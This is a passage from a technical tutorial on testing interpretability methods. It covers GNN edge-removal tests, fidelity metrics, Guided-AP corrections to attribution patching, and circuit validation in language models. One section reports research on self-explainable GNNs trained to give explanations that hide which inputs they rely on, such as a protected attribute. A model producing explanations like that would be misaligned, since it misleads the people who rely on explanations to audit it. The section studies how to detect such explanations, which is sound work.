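The proof goes layer by layer. Neither intervention changes the node features, so the nodes start with the same values in both runs. In the first layer, each remaining edge carries the same message with the same weight in both runs. The suppressed run also includes some zeros, but these make no difference. Every node therefore has the same value in both runs after the first layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Any output that depends only on the nodes' final values is then the same too.

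GIN, which adds its messages with weights of 1, meets both conditions. GCN and GATv2 fail the second because deleting an edge changes a node's degree in GCN and its attention weights in GATv2. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a layer that multiplies each of n messages by n and then averages them fails both, even though its output is the sum of the messages.

When a network adds its messages, the gap between the two interventions at a node in the first layer comes entirely from the edges that remain:

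gap = Σ over remaining edges of (new weight − old weight) · message

The averaging example fits this formula if we write the average as a sum with weights of ⅓. Deleting two edges raises the remaining edge's weight to 1, so the gap is (1 − ⅓) · 6 = 4, which is the difference between 6 and 2. Large changes in weight don't always produce a large gap, because the reweighted messages can cancel out.

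Di Mauro and colleagues also tried removing every possible set of edges from a small graph, using untrained networks. The largest difference in logits between the two interventions was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, which can either sum or average its messages, it was 0 with a sum and 0.410 with an average.

Some evaluations use both conventions. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) tests networks for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join several nodes. After removing neighbours, it rescales the remaining weights for node predictions but not for edge predictions, because edge predictions are exact sums. Each choice suits its network, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

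### Crossing the ranking with the test

Many explainers perturb the network while calculating their scores, so their design includes a choice of intervention. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether that choice affects how well a ranking performs under each kind of removal.

They ranked edges with two versions of edge integrated gradients. The structural version applies the edge strengths before the network calculates its degrees or attention weights, and the message version applies them to the messages afterwards. They then removed up to half the edges in the order of each ranking, once by structural deletion and once by message suppression. The score is the area under the curve of output change, which they call F. Writing the ranking's intervention first and the test's second, with S for structural deletion and M for message suppression, they compare the rankings under each test:

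C_S = F_SS − F_MS

C_M = F_MM − F_SM

If C_S and C_M are both positive, each ranking has the larger area under its own intervention. Their sum, D, is the interaction, which measures how much the difference in area between the rankings changes with the test. D can be positive even if one ranking does better on both tests. For example, if C_S = 2 and C_M = −1, the structural ranking has the larger area both times, but D is 1.

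Di Mauro and colleagues used nine graph classification datasets, four of them synthetic. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 40 networks, ten at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. GIN served as a control, since the two interventions should agree on it exactly. The largest gap in any of the nine GIN combinations was about 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error. After they excluded a toxicity dataset on which the classifiers had learned almost nothing, 11 combinations with GCN or GATv2 remained. The table shows the differences in the area for the target logit for six of them.

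| Dataset and network | C_S | C_M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

D was reliably positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. In all but the last two rows of the table, each ranking did better under its own intervention. The differences are sizable. Dividing an area by 0.5, the range of removal fractions, gives an average. The 0.89 on Mutagenicity therefore means that, under structural deletion, the structural ranking lowered the logit by an average of about 1.8 more than the message ranking did.

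The exception on BA-2Motifs is hard to interpret because D varies with depth. D was 0.43 for networks with two layers and −0.92 for those with four, so the pooled value of −0.26 is far from both.

The pattern resembles the fly-vision result, where gradient scores predicted measured effects much better when both used the same replacement value. It also means that the choice of how to remove edges may determine which of two explainers scores better on a GCN. A larger area doesn't mean a ranking is better in general, and Di Mauro and colleagues don't claim that either intervention is the right one.

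### Which output, and which edges

The result can also depend on which output is measured. Suppose a network's two logits are 3 and 1, and removing an edge lowers them to 2 and 0. The target logit falls by 1, but the margin between the classes and the target's probability stay the same.

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the analysis with the margin and the probability. The number of combinations with a positive interaction hardly changed (10 for the logit, 9 for the margin and 10 for the probability), but they were not all the same combinations. SPMotif had a positive interaction only for the logit, and BA-2Motifs only for the probability.

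Di Mauro and colleagues also had to decide what counts as one edge. A GNN treats an undirected edge as two arcs, one in each direction, and in the main analysis they ranked and removed the arcs separately. Removing one arc of a chemical bond stops messages in one direction only, which has no counterpart in the molecule. When they added the scores of the two arcs and removed both together, each ranking did better under its own intervention in all 11 combinations. On BA-2Motifs, D changed from −0.26 to 0.33.

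### GNNExplainer under both tests

GNNExplainer's usual implementation suppresses messages. Di Mauro and colleagues built a second version that applies the mask before the network calculates degrees or attention. Each mask did better under its own intervention in only four of the 11 combinations, compared with nine for integrated gradients. On BA-MultiShapes, each mask did better under the other one's intervention.

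One likely reason is that GNNExplainer searches for edges that preserve the prediction when kept, while this test removes them. Edges can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, so a mask that does well on the first criterion can do badly on the second. Another reason is that restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave only weakly correlated rankings. In a pilot, training for up to 1,600 rounds did not fix this instability, and the main comparison used only 100 rounds.

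A simpler comparison keeps each ranking from the usual version fixed and changes only the test, which avoids some of the difficulty. The two interventions gave reliably different areas in seven of the 11 combinations for the logit and nine for the probability, but the difference was not always in the same direction. On BA-2Motifs, message suppression had the larger effect on the logit, while structural deletion had the larger effect on the probability. These results are for particular rankings, and a new set of restarts might change them.

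The study also covers only graph classification, and all three GATv2 combinations use molecular data, so it can't separate the effect of the attention design from that of the data. Di Mauro and colleagues chose the logit as the main output after discarding an earlier run, so they say their analysis plan is not a clean preregistration. The proof and the GIN control don't depend on these choices, but the count of nine out of 11 is a less reliable guide to other networks.

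### Graphs unlike the training data

Even after we specify the intervention, removing edges can take the network off-distribution, just as deleting pixels or words can. Deleting bonds can produce chemically impossible molecules, and suppressing messages can produce internal states that never arise when the graph is intact.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) says this problem is especially severe for Fid+ in self-explainable networks, because these networks never train on the part of the graph outside the explanation. Fid− is safer for them because the classifier trains on extracted subgraphs.

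Di Mauro and colleagues briefly describe three proposed repairs. GInX-Eval (Amara et al., 2023) retrains the network on graphs with edges removed, much as ROAR does for images. Like ROAR, it tests a different network from the one being explained, and it assumes that both networks rely on the same edges.

Robust Fidelity, from Zheng and colleagues in 2024, leaves the network unchanged and repeatedly deletes a random subset of the explanation's edges, rather than all of them, then averages the results. This relies on the assumptions that lightly thinned graphs are close enough to the training data and that thinning reveals what complete removal would. The second assumption fails when edges can replace each other. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction and each is deleted with probability 0.3, both are deleted in only 9% of the samples, so the average loss is 9% of the loss from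 deleting both.

F-Fidelity, from 2025, fine-tunes the network so that incomplete graphs are more familiar to it. The results apply to the original network only if the fine-tuned one works in the same way. Comparing their predictions on complete graphs is a useful check, but two networks can arrive at the same predictions in different ways.

All three repairs address the difference between the test graphs and the training graphs, but whoever uses them must still choose between structural deletion and message suppression.

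### Metrics that give different answers

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) describes the common fidelity scores with one formula. Sufficiency is the average change in the prediction when the explanation stays fixed and the rest of the graph changes. Necessity is the average change when the explanation changes and the rest stays fixed. The scores differ in which changes they allow and how they measure the effect. Some set features to zero, some delete every edge in one part, and others delete a random sample.

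They prove that, depending on the network and the graph, replacing one set of allowed changes with another can move an explanation's score from one end of the scale to the other. The effect is much smaller in their example from practice, a test of three networks on a synthetic dataset. The top two networks had sufficiency scores of 81 and 78 under one set of changes, and 82 and 84 under another. The order reversed, but the standard deviations over five training runs were as large as 3, so the reversal could be noise.

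A second result is that Fid+ and its robust version don't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant edges. When a one-layer GNN runs on a chain of nodes, the only other node that can affect the prediction for the first node is its neighbour. An explanation containing just the edge between them gets the same Fid+ as one containing the whole chain, because deleting either cuts the first node off. Random deletion doesn't help if each edge is deleted with a fixed probability, because the chance of losing the relevant edge doesn't depend on how many other edges the explanation contains.

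Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of edges instead. If only one edge is relevant, deleting one at random removes it half the time from an explanation of two edges, but only a tenth of the time from an explanation of ten. They tested this on explanations from GSAT, a self-explainable network. When the explanation grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, the necessity score fell from 54 to 34, while the robust version of Fid+ rose only from 18 to 21.

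They also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation can be uninformative. Some GNNs are injective, meaning they never treat two different neighbourhoods as the same. If such a network has L layers, the only perfectly faithful explanation of its prediction about a node is everything within L steps of that node, and the only one for a prediction about a whole graph is the whole graph. These explanations don't depend on what the network has learned, so a useful explanation has to be smaller and therefore less than perfectly faithful.

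### Explanations that only encode the answer

In a self-explainable GNN, the extractor receives the whole graph and selects a subgraph, which is the classifier's only input. The extractor can therefore predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of subgraph.

*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that classifies graphs by whether they have more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, connected to nothing. The network's extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then outputs the violet node as the explanation if there are more blue and the green node otherwise. The classifier answers yes for violet and no for green. The network is always right, but the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

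They prove that several popular designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way if some set of nodes appears in every graph and can serve as the code. They then deliberately trained networks to do this, using background patches in images of digits and punctuation in film reviews. In 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, the explanations closely matched the chosen ones, and accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points. Someone who controls the training could therefore hide a network's use of a protected attribute. In a further experiment, networks learned to highlight the parts that people expected while also relying on others, so an explanation can agree with human judgement and still leave out parts the network uses.

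Since nearly all of these explanations are wrong by design, a good faithfulness test should reject them. The table gives the percentage each test rejected for GSAT, with up to 50 altered versions of each graph.

| Dataset | Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | Delete the explanation (Fid+) | Delete random edges outside it | Swap the rest for another graph's | Extension test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
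| Red and blue nodes | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| Digit images | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG molecules | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| Film reviews | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

The coloured-node example shows why the standard tests fail. Deleting edges has no effect if the network only counts nodes. Keeping only the green node removes every red and blue node, so their counts are equal at zero. The extractor then chooses green again, and the prediction stays the same.

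The last column is the test that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the extension sufficiency test (EST). It keeps the explanation R, adds back different parts of the graph G, and records the largest change in the prediction f:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( f(G), f(G′) )

where d measures the difference between two predictions. Suppose a graph has three blue nodes and two red ones, so the explanation is the violet node. One extension keeps the violet node, both red nodes and a single blue one. There are now more red nodes than blue, the prediction flips, and the test rejects the explanation. An explanation passes the full test only if the prediction survives every extension, as it must for a prime implicant. In practice the test samples extensions, so it can miss the one that matters.

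EST was the most consistent test, though not the best in every comparison. Its extensions can be off-distribution, and because the test takes the largest change, one strange graph is enough to reject a good explanation. Trying more extensions catches more bad explanations (up to about 65% of them in one analysis) but can also reject more good ones. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject some good explanations than let users trust bad ones.

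EST's other weakness is that it can't detect irrelevant parts of an explanation. An explanation that contains the whole graph always passes, since nothing remains to add back. For a GSAT network trained normally on the film reviews, every explanation was the entire graph, and EST rejected none of them.

Networks can also learn such codes without an attacker. Azzolin and colleagues trained several networks normally, with settings that favour small explanations. One of them, SMGNN, classified the digit images with about 87% accuracy while highlighting background patches. EST rejected 99.5% of these explanations. On film reviews, the same design highlighted emotional words, and EST rejected only about 4% of its explanations. Testing each trained network is therefore more reliable than trusting the reputation of its design.

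### Planted motifs as ground truth

Synthetic datasets seem to offer an alternative to deletion tests. The researcher plants a small pattern, or motif, that determines the label, then checks whether the explainer highlights it. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* treats fidelity scores as unreliable, so it takes a similar approach with human annotations.

We know from a planted motif how the researcher generated the label, but not how the network predicts it. In BA-2Motifs, one class contains a five-node cycle and the other a five-node "house", a square with a triangular roof. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge. If the rest of the graph has no triangles, a network can identify the class by detecting a triangle. A correct explanation of that network would highlight only the three edges of the roof, half of the house's six. An explainer that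 highlighted all six would get a perfect score even though the network uses only three of them.

Faber and colleagues set out problems of this kind in 2021. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, summarise them:

- Several patterns may reveal the same label, and the network may use a different one from the pattern that the researcher marked.
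- The network may be a poor predictor that has not learned the motif at all.
- The motif may be so easy to find that a random choice of nodes or edges recovers it.

The synthetic distance task in Di Mauro and colleagues' study illustrates the second problem. Each graph contains two houses, and the label depends on how far apart they are. The marked explanation consists of the houses and the shortest path between them. GIN networks with five layers were 100% accurate, but those with two layers were only 62% accurate, probably because they couldn't pass information far enough. The marked edges are the same for both, but they can't fully explain how the shallow networks make their predictions.

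*GNNInterpreter* (2022) uses an intervention to show that a network can assign a graph to a class based on only part of the motif planted for that class. The method generates graphs that a trained network strongly associates with a class. For some classes, these graphs matched the planted motif exactly, but for others they contained only part of it. When the researchers built graphs with the partial pattern but not the full motif, the network put a large share of them in the motif's class. An explanation that matched the planted motif would therefore have been wrong for this network.

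Agarwal and colleagues respond with a generator, ShapeGGen, that produces graphs without redundant or trivial explanations. If several explanations are valid, their accuracy score compares the explainer's output with each and uses the best match. This removes some of the ambiguity in the data, but it can't guarantee that a particular network learned the intended rule. Researchers still need to test the network by removing or altering the motif before they treat the motif as the correct explanation for that network.

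### A benchmark without planted answers

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, evaluate explainers entirely by how the network behaves. Their framework, published in July, measures four properties. Its scores for edges work as follows:

- Effective compactness is the number of edges that one has to remove, in ranked order, before the prediction changes. The count stops at 100.
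- Pertinence is the share of those removals after which the output is lower than it would be with the edges in random order.
- Stability is how similar the scores are when the explainer runs twice on the same input.
- Time is how long an explanation takes.

The experiments tested eight explainers on ten tasks, using two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks. The table gives the average edge scores of six explainers for node classification.

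| Explainer | Pertinence | Edges removed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 43.1 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 42.1 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 42.8 | 0.96 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 61.4 | 0.86 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input for most tasks because it was nearly as good as integrated gradients and up to about 100 times faster. This is reasonable advice for finding which edges to delete to change a prediction. Their results are weaker evidence that GNNExplainer explains badly, because pertinence and compactness both favor methods that find necessary edges, and GNNExplainer is designed to find sufficient ones. They also used structural deletion, removing each edge from the graph before running the network again. Suppressing messages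 instead might give a different ranking.

An explanation can have a pertinence below 0.5 without being worse than chance, because ties count as failures. If a ranking beats the random order after 40% of the removals and ties with it after the other 60%, it scores 0.4 even though the random order never does better. Nerini and colleagues explain this, yet their guidelines for practitioners advise rejecting explanations that score below 0.5.

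GNNExplainer's stability of 0.96 can be consistent with the weak correlations that Di Mauro and colleagues found between its restarts, because the two results come from different measures as well as different networks and settings. The stability score compares the sizes of the edge scores, while a ranking uses only their order. If one run gives two edges 0.51 and 0.49, and the next gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the stability is 0.98 although the ranking has reversed. Anyone who deletes edges in ranked order should therefore check the stability of the ranking itself.

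The benchmark is also limited to explainers that have an open-source licence and can score both edges and features on every task, which excludes PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Nerini and colleagues' own software is proprietary, so other researchers can't simply rerun the comparison with the missing methods.

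## Using a few exact interventions to correct many attributions

On a small graph, a researcher can delete the edges one at a time and measure every effect exactly. One layer of a large language model can have more than 25,000 neurons, so a researcher studying many layers and prompts can measure only a few effects exactly. Attributions can help choose which ones to measure, and the measurements then show how far off the attributions are.

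### Ranking by attribution and verifying the top

The simplest combination, rank-and-verify, ranks every component by its attribution and then intervenes on as many of the top ones as the budget allows. The verified effects are exact for the chosen prompt, replacement value and output, so this removes false positives from the top of the list. Components below the cut-off are not checked, so the method can miss important ones. In GPT-2 Small, for example, attribution patching ranks the important repeated-word head 27th, so verifying only the top 20 heads would miss it.

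Intervening on a random sample from below the cut-off gives an estimate of how many large effects the ranking missed. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons. A researcher patches the 100 top-ranked neurons and finds that 60 have effects above some chosen size. The researcher then patches 300 of the other 9,900 at random and finds three more. Scaling up gives 3/300 · 9,900 = 99 missed neurons, so the estimated miss rate is 99 / (60 + 99), or 62%. The estimate is rough because it is based on only three neurons. The 95% interval is about 20 to 290 missed neurons, or a miss rate between 25% and 83%.

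If none of n sampled neurons has a large effect, the 95% upper limit on the share that do is about 3/n. With 300 samples the limit is 1%, so the attributions could still have missed nearly 100 neurons with large effects. Lowering the limit to 10 neurons takes about 2,600 interventions, a quarter of the layer. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off can help if the missed neurons are concentrated there, as long as the calculation accounts for the unequal chances of selection.

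The sample gives an estimate of how many neurons the ranking missed but doesn't identify them. It also shows the size and direction of the error in each sampled attribution, and the other attributions may have similar errors.

### Guided-AP on a single prompt

Guided-AP, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang introduced in October 2026 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses the sampled errors to adjust the estimates it hasn't checked. Screen-Flag-Fix also repairs selected estimates, but it calculates the repairs from curvature. For one prompt and one layer, with a budget of 256 exact patches, Guided-AP works as follows:

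1. Run attribution patching on every component.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch eight random components from each group. These 64 are the pilot sample.
3. Subtract each pilot component's estimate from its true effect, and take the median of these errors.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest estimates outside the pilot.
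5. Use the exact effects for all 256 measured components, and add the median error to every other estimate.

A hypothetical example with five components and a budget of two interventions shows why this can beat rank-and-verify. The last two columns give the error remaining under each plan.

| Component | Estimate | True effect | Verify 1 and 2 | Verify 1, measure 3, shift the rest by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
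| 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The first estimate is much too high, so both plans verify it. The other four are too low by similar amounts, so measuring one of them is enough to correct the rest almost completely.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang prove that the total error falls, relative to rank-and-verify with the same number of patches, by

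H − E − C

H is the error that the best shift would remove from the unmeasured components. E is the loss that occurs because the pilot's median differs from that best shift. C is the extra error that rank-and-verify would have removed by using the pilot's patches on larger estimates. If we measure component 4 instead of component 3, the shift is 0.2. Components 2, 3 and 5 were each too low by 0.3, so H is 0.9 and E is 0.3. Verifying component 2 would have removed an error of 0.3 instead of 0.2, so C is 0.1. The gain is H − E − C = 0.5, which leaves a total error of 0.3.

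A small pilot is usually enough to find a typical error. By their bound, the median of 64 pilot errors has at least a 98% chance of falling between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the layer's errors. But the bound doesn't guarantee that a shift will help. If half the estimates are too high and half are too low, the best shift is close to zero, and the pilot does little to improve the estimates.

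The pilot also has to be representative. Verifying the top components and reusing their errors to estimate the shift takes fewer interventions, but it can make the estimates worse. In the five-component case, the errors of components 1 and 2 are −2.0 and 0.3, with a median of −0.85. Shifting the other three by −0.85 gives a total error of 3.35, compared with 3.1 for the original estimates. When the researchers tried this shortcut on real models, it did worse than plain verification in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

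### How much the correction gains

The tests covered the MLP neurons in three layers of each of three models. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual completion and subject–verb agreement, and the output was the difference between the logits of the correct and contrasting answers. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's average error was than rank-and-verify's for the same running time.

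| Model | Neurons per layer | Indirect object | Factual | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The correction consistently reduces the error, but the error was already small. On factual completion in Gemma-2-9B, the total error of plain attribution patching was 1.83% of the total size of the effects. Rank-and-verify reduced it to 1.73% and Guided-AP to 1.23%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects in the main Gemma tests, so the correction adds little if the goal is only to find the most important neurons. It is more useful for estimating thousands of small effects.

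The shifts are so small that rounding affects them. When the researchers scored the same Gemma estimates against outputs calculated with higher precision, the gains fell to between 10% and 23%. Recalculating the shifts from the more precise measurements brought the gains back to between 16% and 25%.

Guided-AP took one to two seconds per layer on Gemma. Applying the second-order correction to 256 neurons took about 19 seconds and left a larger error than Guided-AP did. Patching every neuron took one to two minutes, which is practical for a single prompt and layer, so the time saved matters mainly in larger studies. The best method also depends on the accuracy needed. To get the error below 1% on indirect object identification, rank-and-verify needed 2,416 patches and took 16 seconds, while Guided-AP took 2 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, rank-and-verify needed only 32 patches and was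 faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP never got the error below 1% with its fixed budget.

### Learning from earlier prompts

A second version of Guided-AP reuses errors from earlier prompts of the same task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model and task, they made 1,600 exact measurements over 50 prompts, starting with the heads that had the largest estimates on each prompt. They then evaluated the method on 100 new prompts.

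Deciding which heads to verify on a new prompt requires the typical size of each head's recorded errors, while correcting a head's average effect over the whole task requires the average of its errors, with their signs. If a head's estimated effect is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its average needs no correction, but the head is worth patching on every prompt.

For average effects on factual completion, the correction lowered the error by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B without any patching on the new prompts. Only 13% to 18% of the heads had exact measurements, and the others kept their original estimates, so a few heads must have caused most of the error. Using the measured effects directly as averages gave errors 6 to 15 times larger than correcting the estimates did, probably because a head's effect varies more between prompts than the error in its estimate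 does.

On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same correction made the averages 52% worse. The researchers think this probably happened because Guided-AP measures heads mainly on prompts where their estimates are large. If a head's error is 1 on the tenth of prompts where its estimate is large and 0.1 on the rest, its average error is 0.19. But measurements taken only on the first kind of prompt suggest a correction of 1, which leaves an error of 0.81. In general, a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. Measuring heads on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias, but it would use more patches on heads that need no correction.

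Learning which heads to verify also had mixed results. The researchers compared it with rank-and-verify using the same total compute, assuming 10,000 prompts and at least 16 patches on each. At the smallest compute budget, the learned choice lowered the error on indirect object identification by 12% in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. On factual completion, it raised the error by about 20% in both models, because the heads with the largest estimates already tended to have the largest errors.

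Even where learning helps, it saves computation only in studies with many prompts. The projected break-even point is roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts for correcting averages and 1,900 to 24,000 for choosing what to verify with 16 patches per prompt. At the speed reported for Qwen3-8B, exact patching of all 1,152 heads on 100 prompts would take about 17 minutes, so someone who needs the average effects for one task could measure them directly.

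### Attribution graphs tested by intervention

An attribution graph contains much more to verify than a list of scores, because it has an arrow for every effect of one internal feature on another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, produced such graphs at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the models' MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are meant to be interpretable. For each prompt, they held the attention weights and normalisation divisors fixed and added back whatever the replacement got wrong, so that its output matched the original model's exactly. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is then

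a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the strength of its connection to t on that prompt.

The arrows into a feature in the attribution graph add up exactly to its input in the replacement model. But the original model may compute the same output differently, so Ameisen and colleagues changed features in that model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted.

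One of their graphs shows how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features compute the last digit, while others compute the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit features were disrupted, the size features were mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. That fits the graph, and the final 8 is what we would expect if the model had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The interventions therefore support the division into two paths better than a precise account of the arithmetic.

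The case studies test only a small share of each graph. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, but the researchers typically change a few groups of similar features and check the direction of the effects on other groups. They also try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes agreement more likely. Ameisen and colleagues call this level of validation "very coarse".

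In broader tests, they found that the influence calculated from the graph for pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second. That is high enough for choosing which effects to test, but too low for trusting any particular arrow. They also made the same change in the replacement and in the original model and compared the results one layer later. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared change unexplained even with perfect scaling. The agreement got much worse over later layers.

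These case studies can't reveal some errors, because their interventions hold attention fixed, as the graphs do. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, "B", to features on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right option, because that depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to. Interventions with fixed attention could confirm every arrow in that graph without revealing the missing step.

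Later work has mostly extended the method and made it easier to use. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Haiku's behaviour in a variety of contexts. Anthropic has released open-source tools and used them on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The software package, *circuit-tracer* (listed on PyPI), lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes, so other researchers can test arrows that the original case studies left out. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts attribution graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

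### Retesting edges proposed by statistics

A graph's edges can also come from correlations between the effects of interventions. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) patched GPT-2 Small's residual stream at one location (a layer and token position) at a time. They drew an edge between two locations when the effects of patching them rose and fell together across prompts. With 120 locations, this takes 120 patched runs per prompt, while patching every pair would take 7,140.

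Two patch effects can be correlated without either location affecting the other, for example if both patches work better on prompts where the model is more confident. A second version of the graph uses partial correlations, which remove whatever the other locations can explain linearly.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri then retested some of the edges by paired patching. They used each of four rules to select 50 edges on one set of prompts, then tested those edges on another set. "Influence" in the table is the effect of patching the earlier location on the activation at the later one. "Mediation" is how much patching the earlier location adds to the change in output when the later one is already patched.

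| How they chose the edges | Mean influence | Edges with detectable influence | Mean mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation | 0.37 | 50 of 50 | 0.02 |
| Highest partial correlation | 0.31 | 45 of 50 | 0.05 |
| At random | 0.12 | 29 of 50 | 0.07 |
| Low correlation | 0.10 | 33 of 50 | 0.11 |

The correlations did pick out pairs in which the first location affects the second, but many pairs will pass this test because the residual stream carries each value forward to later layers at the same position. The selected edges affected the output no more than random ones did. Mediation varied so much between edges that the differences in the last column may be noise, but there is no sign that a high correlation identifies the connections that matter for the task.

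The bottom row works like the random sample in rank-and-verify. Two-thirds of the low-ranked edges had a detectable influence, so an edge's absence from the graph is poor evidence that the two locations are unconnected.

The graphs also added little information to the patch effects. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri trained a classifier to tell which of two ways of corrupting the prompts had produced a graph. It was 100% accurate with the best graph features, but also with the raw patch effects.

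### From a verified ranking to a tested set

Researchers can't infer what a set of components does together from their individual effects, even when those effects are exact, as the backup heads and the fly-vision model showed. Guided-AP reduces error only in the individual effects, so researchers still have to test a proposed circuit by removing or keeping the whole set.

Removing many components damages almost any behaviour, so the damage from removing a circuit needs a comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares it with the damage from removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and with the damage from removing the circuits for other tasks. Suppose a model's accuracy on addition is normally 90%, but falls to 70% without a random set, 25% without the addition circuit and 27% without the circuits for other tasks. The addition circuit clearly matters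 more than a random set, but it is hardly specific to addition.

The study covers five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of components (heads and MLP blocks) with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these selections. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons as the components. Each cell gives the result for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), then for relevance patching.

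| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit | 89%, 78% | 4%, 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but barely specific to their tasks, and the neuron circuits are the reverse. Replacing components with average values instead of zeros led to the same conclusions. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neurons, so using more interpretable units did not make circuits both consistent and specific.

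The lack of specificity comes partly from using whole heads and MLP blocks as units. Gemma-2-2B has 234 of these units, of which only 26 are MLP blocks. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, so a circuit of about 23 components contains most of the MLP blocks in the model. Removing them would probably damage every task. Few MLP blocks also remain outside the circuit from which to draw a matching random set.

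For most tasks, removing only the components that belonged to that task's circuit and not another's still hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception. When its components were removed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. Removing the whole neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged, a failure that no ranking of neurons could show.

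The choice of attribution method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they shared divided by the number that appeared in at least one of them. For heads and MLP blocks, the average overlap was 0.23 between the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task, and 0.56 between the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks.

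## How to settle a disagreement

Suppose an attribution method gives one attention head the highest score in a language model, but ablating that head changes nothing. The score could be wrong, the ablation could be misleading, or both numbers could be right answers to different questions. This procedure rules out the simplest explanations first:

1. Decide whether the question concerns the model or the world.
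2. Write both results as estimands and recompute them with the same unit, replacement value, output, position and averaging.
3. If they still differ, measure the disputed items exactly.
4. Check the intervention with other replacement values, joint removals, a test for unnatural states, and repeats.
5. Report what remains unresolved.

### Model or world

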